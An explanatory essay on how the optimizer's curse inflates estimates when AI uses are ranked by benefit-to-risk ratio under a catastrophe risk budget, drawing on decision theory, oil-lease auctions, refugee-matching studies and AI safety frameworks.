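# The optimizer's curse when AI uses are ranked by estimated benefit-to-risk ratio

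## What does it mean to rank AI uses by benefit per unit of risk?

When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse. The usual example is a business investment, but the effect does not depend on what the options are.

Ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of risk is one way to decide which uses to permit. A "use" here means a way of developing or deploying AI that a decision-maker can allow or refuse separately from the others. AI systems can help to design drugs and repair software, but they might also help terrorists to acquire a biological weapon, or escape human control and do large-scale harm themselves. A government or company that will tolerate only a small total probability of such a catastrophe must divide that limited risk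 among uses, and an obvious way to do so is to favour the uses that yield the most benefit per unit of risk.

### The ranking rule

The decision-maker first sets a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophe it will accept over a period such as a year. For each use, analysts estimate the benefit and the added probability of catastrophe, then divide the benefit by that probability to get the benefit-to-risk ratio. The decision-maker then accepts uses in order from the highest ratio to the lowest until the budget runs out.

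Here is an invented example with four uses. None of the figures describes a real estimate.

| Use | Benefit (billions of dollars a year) | Added risk (chances per million a year) | Ratio | Running total of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Tutoring | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Software repair | 60 | 5 | 12 | 6.1 |
| Automated AI research | 100 | 50 | 2 | 56.1 |

A risk budget of 6.1 chances per million allows the first three uses, which together produce 100 billion dollars a year in benefits. Someone who ranked uses by benefit alone would start with automated AI research, and the same budget would cover only about an eighth of it, worth some 12 billion dollars.

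If the figures are exact and uses can grow or shrink freely, no plan with the same total risk of 6.1 does better than the one the ranking picks. Any other such plan must give some risk to automated AI research and withhold some from at least one of the other three uses. Moving one chance in a million from automated AI research to software repair, for example, loses 2 billion and gains 12 billion. Every move of this kind raises the total benefit, and such moves remain possible until the plan matches the ranking's.

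*Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) sets out the same rule for a government agency choosing public projects under a fixed budget. In its example, the agency has five projects to choose from and 70 units of money. It funds the project with a ratio of 4, then the one with a ratio of 2.5, and spends what remains on two thirds of a project with a ratio of 2. The critical ratio is therefore 2, and the agency fully funds every project above it and none below it. The critical ratio also shows how much a larger budget would be worth, since one more unit of money would buy two more units of benefit.

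The same reading applies to risk. In the four-use example, the last one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe allowed by the budget adds 12 billion dollars of benefit, and the next would add only 2 billion. A decision-maker with no risk budget who charged each use a price between 2 and 12 billion dollars per one-in-a-million chance would accept the same three uses. Multiplying that price by a million gives the implied value of avoiding a certain catastrophe, which is between 2 and 12 quadrillion dollars. Anyone who sets a risk budget implicitly puts a value of this sort on the catastrophe.

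Even with exact figures, the result depends on Weinstein and Zeckhauser's assumptions that the projects are independent and that the agency can carry out any fraction of a project for the same fraction of its cost and benefit. AI uses only partly meet these assumptions. A regulator can license half as many laboratories, but halving the number of users may not halve the risk if one malicious user is enough to cause the harm. When each use must be approved in full or not at all, the ranking can also select a worse set of uses. With a budget of 5, it admits drug design and tutoring, worth 40 billion together, which leaves too little room for software repair, even though software repair alone would have used the whole budget and been worth 60 billion. The problem is smaller when each use takes only a small share of the budget.

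Independence is probably the harder condition to meet. Adding up the risks of separate uses causes little error when each is a few chances per million, because two catastrophes are very unlikely to both occur. But if several uses rely on the same model, and the main danger is that someone steals it, refusing one use removes hardly any risk, and adding their risks counts the same danger several times.

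### Estimates and true values

A real decision-maker has estimates rather than exact figures, and the theory of the optimizer's curse compares each estimate with a "true value". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer, defines an option's true expected value as the one an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, a usage it traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley. The executive in its example has three months and 50,000 dollars, so can only estimate this value.

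A true value in this sense is the figure that a complete analysis of the available evidence would give, not the outcome. If AI tutoring really adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, a year without a catastrophe is little evidence about whether that figure was right.

Estimates can miss the true value in two ways. Suppose a hundred teams each estimate the yearly benefit of tutoring, whose true value is 20 billion. If their answers scatter evenly around 20, the estimates contain noise, which is random error that is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. If the answers scatter around 30, perhaps because every team relied on the same optimistic sales forecasts, the estimates also have a bias of 10 billion. Bias is error that goes in one direction on average before anyone selects among the estimates. This definition excludes errors caused by selection, because picking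 the best-looking estimates can produce a group that is off in one direction on average even when the full set is not.

Errors in estimates of very small probabilities are more likely to be multiplicative than additive. An analyst who puts a risk at one in a million may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but cannot have overestimated it by more than one in a million, since no probability is below zero. Such errors are usually modeled as lognormal, which means that the true value is multiplied or divided by some factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two thirds of estimates of tutoring's risk will fall between 0.1 and 10 chances per million. An estimate of 0.1 would tie tutoring with drug design at the top of the table, and an estimate of 10 would tie it with automated AI research at the bottom. Errors of this size would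 be enough to scramble the order, though how noisy actual estimates are is an empirical question.

### The "true" probability of an unprecedented event

For benefits, the idea of a complete analysis is fairly comfortable. It is less so for the probability of something that has never happened.

The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it stays stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical even though no one has watched one end a civilization, because astronomers agree on the mechanics of orbits and each new observation narrows the probability for everybody. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism itself.

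The argument uses Bayes' rule, under which the odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicted the evidence than its rival did. Suppose one person gives odds of nine to one in favor of a theory on which advanced AI ends in disaster, and another gives odds of one to nine. If that theory and its rival predicted the history of AI so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is one, and both people keep their original odds. More years of the same kind of history would not change those odds either. Some news may even increase their disagreement, because people with different frameworks can update in opposite directions when, for example, a new model finds a large number of unknown software flaws.

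A commenter objects that everyday life already provides more than enough information about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The author replies that the amount of data doesn't matter if none of it distinguishes between the theories. Both seem to me half right, because arguments about AI catastrophe do rest on smaller claims that evidence can test, but the evidence so far has not brought informed people into agreement. The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on precursor events that would count for or against each theory.

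*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the separate difficulty that nobody can fully list the possible events for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), let alone assign probabilities to them. Even a thorough analysis of the listed events would therefore be incomplete.

A weaker notion of truth is enough for the ranking rule. We can define the true probability as the one a complete analysis would give from the decision-maker's starting assumptions, which include some allowance for events nobody has listed. Two decision-makers with different assumptions can then have different true probabilities without either being mistaken. The optimizer's curse still applies, because it concerns the gap between a hurried estimate and a thorough one.

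Someone who thinks every risk in the example is twice as large would still rank the uses in the same order, but the budget of 6.1 would cover only 39% of software repair, and the total benefit would fall from 100 billion to about 63 billion. Disagreements about particular uses can change the order. A person who worries mostly about engineered pandemics may well rank drug design and automated AI research in the opposite order from a person who worries mostly about loss of control.

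### How close practice comes to the rule

The estimates this rule needs barely existed for AI in 2024. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability that trigger extra safety measures. They found that companies used capability thresholds and had no clear limits on risk. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle but considered risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

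Other industries went further long ago. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. Maritime regulators use a ratio of benefit to risk. They calculated aviation's societal benefit per expected death, using company revenues as a proxy for benefit, and applied the figure to shipping.

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and California can now fine large developers up to a million dollars for each violation of their own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none expressed that tolerance as a severity combined with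 a probability. Some quantified only severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage from certain kinds of attack. Without a probability, neither figure can serve as a risk budget. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.

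*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability thresholds were still the usual test. There has been some movement towards the risk estimates the rule needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty, although it accepts risk estimates in words as well as in numbers. Researchers have also begun to build quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a risk budget requires adding risks together, and Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit. Companies also measure added risk against different baselines, including their competitors' models. If each company counts only the risk it adds to a rising baseline, total risk can climb while every increment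 looks small.

The closest thing to a risk budget in recent proposals is an approach described in *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Evaluators express a system's risk as a given chance of a given harm, and the company picks from a menu of safety measures until the risk is low enough. This budget applies to a whole AI system and guides the choice of safeguards. It does not rank the system's uses, which may include both tutoring children and repairing software. Caputo and colleagues are firm that governments and public deliberation, not companies, should determine how much risk is acceptable.

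Benefits are even harder to measure than risks. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's 2025 policy weighed the two in setting deployment standards, but Ziosi and colleagues consider formal cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to measure. The Oxford experts held that risk managers should count the benefits lost when a system isn't released, but concluded that no one can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them with risks. It is hard to predict how much a particular system will help to cure cancer, and harder to compare relief from loneliness with deaths in a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they would have the standard focus on harm, which leaves no usable estimate of benefit for the ratio.

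## Why does the best-looking option disappoint when no estimate is biased?

Better measurement may one day provide estimates of both benefit and risk, but the optimizer's curse would still apply to them. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and proved that choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause it. They considered a simpler case than ranking by ratio, in which each option has a single value, such as the profit from an investment, and an analyst estimates it with some noise.

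In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) compares the winning estimate to the best grade from several exams. A student who sits ten equally hard exams and reports only her best result overstates her ability, even though each exam measured it fairly.

### The proof

Suppose each option has a fixed true value and an unbiased estimate. Call the option with the highest true value B, for best, and the option with the highest estimate W, for winner. B and W may be the same option, but the decision-maker cannot tell whether they are.

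1. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, because W has the highest estimate of all.
2. B's estimate equals B's true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
3. B's true value is at least as high as W's, because B is the best option.

So W's estimated value is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The average gap between the two is the expected post-decision disappointment.

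The second step holds because B is the best option however the estimates turn out, so its errors cancel over many repetitions of the analysis. W's errors don't cancel, even though every option's estimate is unbiased, because which option becomes W depends on the errors. An option wins more often when its error is positive, so positive errors are overrepresented in the repetitions it wins.

The same steps show that the average disappointment equals the average amount by which W's estimate exceeds B's plus the average value that the decision-maker loses by choosing W instead of B. Neither amount can be negative, so the average disappointment is zero only if the best option ranks first every time.

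This effect holds on average. A particular winner may well do better than its estimate, and luck also makes an option's outcome differ from its true value. Over many decisions the luck cancels out, but the winners' average outcome is still below their average estimate.

### How large the disappointment is

The disappointment is easiest to calculate when all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with the same spread. If three options are each worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. In the figures that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, the disappointment is 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. It reaches about 2 for thirty options and 2.51 for a hundred.

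These figures scale with the noise. If estimates of the yearly benefit of AI uses have noise of 10 billion dollars, the top-ranked of three equally good uses will fall short of its estimate by 8.5 billion on average, and the top-ranked of a hundred by 25 billion. Each extra option adds less to the average shortfall than the one before, so going from ten options to a hundred increases it about as much as going from one to four.

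The chance of a pleasant surprise shrinks much faster as options are added. If all the options have the same true value, the winning estimate is too low only when every estimate is too low. Each added option halves the chance of that, so it is one in eight with three options and one in 1,024 with ten.

Smith and Winkler regard identical true values as, in a sense, the worst possible case for disappointment. The choice also matters least in this case, because every option is equally good and the decision-maker loses only an accurate forecast. When true values differ, the best option is more likely to rank first, and the disappointment is smaller.

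The 2006 paper estimated how quickly the disappointment falls for three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made its figures too low. A consultant noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gave corrected figures. The table below shows some of them, with gaps and disappointments in units of the noise.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment in the 2006 paper | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
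|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, when the gap between options is 1, the same size as the noise, the disappointment is still nearly two thirds of its maximum, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Someone can therefore usually pick the best option and still overestimate what the chosen options will deliver. The original figures had made the curse look minor at gaps this large or larger.

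The average disappointment also depends on how the errors are related. Ben-Haim reprints an illustration with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 10. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winning estimate is 5 too high on average. If the errors always match, the winning estimate is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low otherwise, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the winning estimate is always 10 too high.

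Estimates for AI uses probably share a good deal of error, since analysts may rely on the same forecast of how capable next year's models will be. With bell-shaped errors, a correlation of one half between every pair of estimates cuts the disappointment by about 29%. The smaller disappointment doesn't mean the estimates are more accurate. A shared error moves all the estimates together, so it can make them badly wrong without changing which option ranks first.

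### Why noisy options win too often

So far every estimate has been equally noisy. Suppose instead that an analyst knows one option is worth exactly 1, and that five others are worth 0 but their estimates have noise of 2. Each worthless option has a 31% chance of an estimate above 1. The chance that all five estimates stay below 1 is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%, so a worthless option ranks first about 84% of the time.

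In this example, the winning estimate averages about 2.42, but the winner's true value averages 0.16. Picking one of the six options at random would average slightly more, at 0.17. Of the 2.26 average disappointment, 1.42 is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the good option's true value, and 0.84 is the value lost by not always choosing the good option. If the noise were 0.5 instead of 2, a worthless option would win only 11% of the time.

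A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* generated a similar case at random. There are ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50 and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each of their labels is 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of the boxes look better than the first even though they hold fewer coins.

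In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes the curse as a naive estimate of the chosen option's value being too optimistic, not as the optimizer making bad decisions. That is right when all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the options, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet. When some estimates are much noisier than others, taking them at face value leads to worse choices as well as worse forecasts. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction helps with both because it discounts high estimates more heavily the noisier they are.

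A list of AI uses is likely to mix familiar ones, such as tutoring, with novel ones that have no track record. If the estimates for the novel uses are noisier, those uses will be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the list, even when they are no better on average. Nobody selects from the bottom, so the underestimates there do not offset the overestimates at the top.

### Oil leases and investment projects

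Petroleum engineers described the problem long before it was called the optimizer's curse. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published an article on bidding for drilling rights in which, according to AAPG Explorer, the term "winner's curse" first appeared. If a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, the company whose geologists made the highest estimate will tend to win it. An auction has many estimates of one object, whereas a ranking has one estimate for each of many options, but the arithmetic is much the same.

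Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the second, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, even if the company still makes a profit. This milder version is the same as post-decision disappointment. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supports the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model in which a company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the tracts it wins.

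Capen and colleagues remarked that a company that outbids two or three rivals may feel fine about it, but one that outbids fifty should feel "ill". If the estimates are bell-shaped and equally noisy, the highest of three is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of fifty-one by about 2.26.

Estimates in this business were very noisy. Thaler reports that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer that the team chose a lognormal distribution partly because the bids followed one. Errors in estimates of small probabilities of catastrophe seem likely to follow the same multiplicative pattern.

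It is less clear whether the oil companies lost money. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. About 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% made a profit. A later analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found that the companies made money overall. But it also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids, and that Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it did. Both results are consistent with a winner's curse, but also with geologists having been too optimistic about oil in the Gulf, which would be bias rather than an effect of selection.

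Experiments separate the two better. Bazerman and Samuelson, whose work Thaler describes, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth 8 dollars. The students' estimates averaged only 5.13 dollars, and this downward bias should have protected them from overpaying. But the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars, so the average winner lost about 2 dollars. In another set of experiments, groups of three to five bidders made profits while groups of six or seven made losses. In a related experiment, experienced managers from construction firms did no better than students, although their firms bid in competitive auctions all the time. The researchers suspected that the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade.

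The same thing can happen without rival bidders. Keith Brown observed in a 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance* that a company's revenue estimates for its investment projects will look too optimistic in hindsight, because the company never carries out the projects with low estimates. Ten years later, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprises", the differences between what decision-makers expect and what they get. Smith and Winkler built on their work.

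Brown's case is more about meeting a minimum standard than beating rivals. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) treats selection by a minimum standard as the most general form of the effect. To satisfice is to accept an option because it is good enough. Marks argues that overvaluation occurs whenever someone chooses a prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Choosing the top-ranked option is a special case in which the threshold is the best rival's estimate.

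The optimizer's curse is worst for options whose true value is below the threshold for acceptance, and mild for those well above it. Suppose a company will go ahead with a project only if its estimated value is above 1, and the estimate has a standard error of 1. If the project is really worth 0, the company will usually reject it, but when it does go ahead, the estimate will average about 1.5, all of it error. If the project is really worth 3, the company will accept it 98% of the time, and the accepted estimates will average only about 0.06 too high.

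A risk budget usually allows several uses, so most of them only have to clear the cut-off, not come first. If a decision-maker accepts the ten highest estimates from a hundred equally good uses, those estimates are too high by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 2.5 for the top one. A larger budget reduces the average disappointment per use but increases the total.

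### The refugee-matching dispute

This effect is easy to demonstrate, but researchers apparently often ignore it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's paper. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to choose better decisions, and reported how much the new decisions would gain. In 53 of them, the reported gain relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened. In 35, this was the same model used to choose the decisions, so any error that made a decision look attractive also raised its reported value. Nine papers gave confidence intervals for the gain, and none of those intervals accounted for the selection.

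Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in American cities to see how large a false gain could be. Resettlement agencies want to place refugees where they are likely to find work, so researchers have proposed algorithms that predict each person's chance of employment in each place and choose the best overall assignment. Earlier studies estimated that these algorithms would raise employment by 22 to 75%.

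The simulation made any such gain impossible. Half of a refugee's chance of finding work depended on personal characteristics and half on the location. No location suited one kind of person better than another, and each had a fixed number of places, so reassigning people could change who found work but not how many were expected to. Bastani and colleagues trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations, and repeated the exercise 250 times. When they followed the method of one of the earlier studies, the model predicted an employment gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

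Errors do not cancel even over a thousand people, as Gelman's post explains. If someone makes many separate choices and picks the better-looking option each time, every choice adds some over-optimism, and averaging over the choices does not remove it. In the simplest case, with two equally good options per choice, the chosen options' estimates are too high by an average of 0.56 times the noise, however many choices there are.

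Only part of the 60% is the optimizer's curse in Smith and Winkler's sense, because some of the models' errors were systematic. Bastani and colleagues show that the usual safeguard, choosing decisions with one set of data and evaluating them with a model trained on another, removes the over-optimism due to noise but not the part due to a model's bias. In their example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until close to the maximum, then drops to zero. A straight line fits nearly all the data well, but it predicts the largest benefit at the maximum dose, so it recommends a dose that has no benefit. A second straight line fitted to new data would make the same mistake. The size of the false gain also depended on the type of model and the details of the simulation, so 60% is not a general estimate of the curse.

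Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also did not show that the real placement algorithms fail. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who had produced one of the original studies, saw the criticism before publication and responded by checking their results in a different way. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), they looked at the real refugees whom the agency happened to have sent where the algorithm would have sent them. Those refugees' employment records give an estimate of the gain that does not depend on the model's predictions.

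In the original data, 33.7% of the refugees had found work, and the model predicted that its assignments would add 13.2 percentage points. The check based only on actual outcomes showed a gain of 14.2 points. Two other checks, which combined outcomes with the model's predictions and corrected those predictions where they were wrong, showed gains of 9.6 and 10.8 points. Bansak and colleagues report no evidence of a winner's curse.

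But the estimates are very uncertain, because few refugees had gone to the location, out of 43, that the algorithm would have chosen for them. The 95% confidence interval for the 14.2-point gain runs from slightly below zero to 28.8, and only one of the three intervals excludes zero. Other versions of the analysis gave clearer evidence of a gain, so at least some of the benefit was probably real. But if the true gain were 8 points, which is inside all three intervals, the model's prediction would have been about two thirds too high.

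The real algorithm might have been less affected by the curse. Bansak and colleagues point out that their models keep predictions away from extremes and so may have understated the differences between locations. If so, the predictions for the chosen placements were already conservative before the algorithm selected the highest.

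## What changes when the options are ranked by a ratio?

So far each option has had one estimate that could be wrong, but a benefit-to-risk ratio depends on two. A use can reach the top of the list because analysts overestimated its benefit, underestimated its risk, or did both. The general proof also applies to the logarithm of the ratio, but it doesn't determine how much of the error comes from each estimate.

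### How the error divides between benefit and risk

The logarithm of a benefit-to-risk ratio is the logarithm of the benefit minus the logarithm of the risk, so its error is the benefit error minus the risk error, both measured in logarithms. In natural logarithms, an estimate that is twice the true value has an error of 0.69, and one that is half the true value has an error of −0.69. An underestimated risk has a negative error, so subtracting it raises the estimated ratio.

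Suppose the two errors are independent and normal (bell-shaped) and average zero, with a standard deviation of b for benefit and r for risk. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the total error has a variance of b² + r². If all the uses have the same true ratio, the use with the largest total error ranks first. On average, that total divides as follows:

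- benefit's share = b² / (b² + r²)
- risk's share = r² / (b² + r²)

To see why, suppose b is 0.5 and r is 1.5. One standard deviation of error is then a factor of about 1.6 for benefit and 4.5 for risk. The variances are 0.25 and 2.25, so the risk error behaves exactly like the sum of nine independent errors, each with the same variance as the benefit error. The total error therefore has ten interchangeable pieces, one from benefit and nine from risk, and each accounts for a tenth of the total on average, whatever the total is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves the general formula in an appendix.

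Suppose ten uses have equal merit. The total error in the logarithm of each estimated ratio has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The highest of ten normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the top-ranked use's logarithm is too high by 2.43 on average, which is a factor of about 11 in the ratio. Overestimated benefit accounts for a tenth of the 2.43, or 0.24, which is a factor of 1.3. Underestimated risk accounts for the remaining 2.19, which is a factor of 9.

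If all ten uses really have the same benefit and risk as tutoring in the earlier table, 20 billion dollars and one chance in a million, then each has a true ratio of 20. The use that ranks first will typically appear to have a benefit of about 25.5 billion dollars and a risk of about 0.11 chances in a million. Its estimated ratio will be about 228, which is higher than drug design's 200.

The risk estimates here are three times as noisy as the benefit estimates, so they contribute nine times as much variance to the error in the ratio. Halving the noise in the risk estimates would therefore reduce the overstatement of the winner's ratio from 11-fold to 4-fold, while halving the noise in the benefit estimates would reduce it only to 10-fold.

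If the uses differ in merit, the winner ranks first partly because it is good. Suppose the logarithms of the true ratios are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimated ratio is then typically 18 times that of an average use. The same rule divides this into a factor of 2.3 for real merit, 1.2 for overestimated benefit and 6.4 for underestimated risk. The overstatement falls to about 8-fold, but risk still contributes nine times as much of the error as benefit on the logarithmic scale.

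### When the two errors are related

The errors in the benefit and risk estimates for the same use may be correlated. If analysts overestimate how many people will adopt a system, they will probably overestimate both its benefit and its risk, which makes the correlation positive. An analyst who is enthusiastic about the system may instead overestimate its benefit and underestimate its risk, which makes the correlation negative.

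Let c be the covariance of the two errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The total variance becomes b² + r² − 2c, and the shares become:

- benefit's share = (b² − c) / (b² + r² − 2c)
- risk's share = (r² − c) / (b² + r² − 2c)

These formulas follow from a result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), with the sign of c reversed because the risk error is subtracted. That paper is about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The table applies the formulas to the ten equal uses.

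| Correlation between benefit and risk errors | Winner's estimated ratio, as a multiple of its true ratio | Estimated benefit, as a multiple of true benefit | True risk, as a multiple of estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 11 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.33 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 8.9 |

A positive correlation between the errors in benefit and risk makes the ratio more accurate, because errors that raise both estimates partly cancel when one is divided by the other. But in this example it hardly improves the estimate of the winner's risk, which is still about nine times too low. The risk errors are much larger, so a use usually wins because its risk is underestimated, and the correlation means its benefit tends to be underestimated too. Above a correlation of one third, the winner's benefit is underestimated on average, so benefit's share of the ratio's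 error is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out a negative share by assuming that the part whose share they calculate has the larger variance. If the two estimates are equally noisy, each contributes half of the ratio's error whatever the correlation.

All these shares are calculated for normally distributed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers the sum of two independent quantities, one of which has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the other quantity's tail is light enough, its average among the selected options eventually falls back to the average for all options as the sum required for selection rises.

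If analysts sometimes overlook a whole route to catastrophe and are wrong by many orders of magnitude, risk errors might have a heavy tail even on a logarithmic scale. The uses at the very top of a long enough list would then be there almost entirely because of such errors, and their true merit would be no better than average. The outcome can be worse if errors and merit are dependent. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low merit, and selecting for ever higher scores drives true merit towards its minimum. These results concern extreme selection, so they apply less to a list of ten uses than to a search through thousands.

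### Dividing by a noisy number

An estimated ratio can also be too high on average when there is only one use, so no selection takes place. Suppose tutoring's benefit is known to be 20 billion dollars and its true risk is one chance per million. A method of estimating the risk gives 0.1 chances per million half the time and 1.9 the other half, so it is right on average. The estimated ratio is then either 200 or about 10.5, which average about 105, more than five times the true ratio of 20. The average is too high because underestimating the risk can raise the ratio without limit, while overestimating it can lower the ratio only towards zero.

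EdoArad (2023), in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, explains the inequality behind this. The average of 1/X is greater than 1 divided by the average of X, for any positive quantity X that varies. The size of the gap is easy to find for a lognormal risk estimate:

1. The average of a lognormal quantity is e to the power of r²/2 times its median, where r is again the standard deviation of the logarithm.
2. The reciprocal of the quantity is also lognormal with the same r, so its average exceeds its own median by the same factor.
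3. The median of the reciprocal is 1 divided by the median of the original. Multiplying the two factors shows that the average reciprocal is e to the power of r² times the reciprocal of the average.

If the risk estimate is right on average and r is 1.5, the estimated ratio averages about 9.5 (e^2.25) times the true ratio. An independent error in the benefit estimate doesn't change this average if the benefit estimate is also right on average.

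The inflation is negligible when the noise is small, at 1% for r = 0.1, but it reaches 28% at r = 0.5. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the average ratio is about 200 times too high. *Estimating the Accuracy of the Return on Investment (ROI) Performance Evaluations* (2014) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of another ratio. The error in the estimated return grew almost in proportion to the errors in benefits and costs while those were below about 30%, then much faster once they passed 40%.

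A risk estimate can be right on average and still be too low most of the time. A lognormal estimate with r at 1.5 that is right on average is too low 77% of the time, and a few very large overestimates make up the difference. Dividing by such an estimate inflates the average ratio by a factor of 9.5. The earlier example of ten uses assumed instead that the logarithms of the estimates were right on average, which lowers that factor to 3.1. If the benefit and risk estimates are both right on average in ordinary units, the winner of the ten uses typically has a ratio about 31 times too high, rather than 11.

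Most of the inflation comes from a small number of risk estimates near zero. When the average ratio is 9.5 times too high, half of that average comes from the 7% of risk estimates that are less than about a thirtieth of the true risk. Uses with such low estimates go to the top of a ranking, almost regardless of their benefit. A use worth only one billion dollars a year would have a ratio five times that of drug design if someone estimated its risk at one in a billion. After a test with no observed failures, a naive analyst might estimate the risk as exactly zero, which makes the ratio infinite.

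### Expected benefit over expected risk

The same arithmetic matters when analysts give a range for the risk instead of a single figure. Suppose a new chemistry assistant would bring 20 billion dollars of benefit, and analysts think it equally likely to add 0.1 or 10 chances in a million of catastrophe. The expected risk is 5.05 chances in a million, and dividing the benefit by it gives a ratio of about 4. If the analysts instead calculate the ratio for each case and average the two, they get (200 + 2) / 2, or 101.

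Software repair has a ratio of 12, which falls between the two ratios calculated for the chemistry assistant. Someone ranking by the expected ratio would choose the chemistry assistant over software repair, take about the same risk, and give up 40 billion dollars of benefit. Dividing expected benefit by expected risk avoids this mistake. It also fits the idea of a risk budget, because a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1 per million and a 50% chance that it is 10 per million amount to a 5.05-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

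Health economists faced the same choice with cost-effectiveness ratios. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) concluded that dividing the mean cost by the mean effect follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis, and that averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

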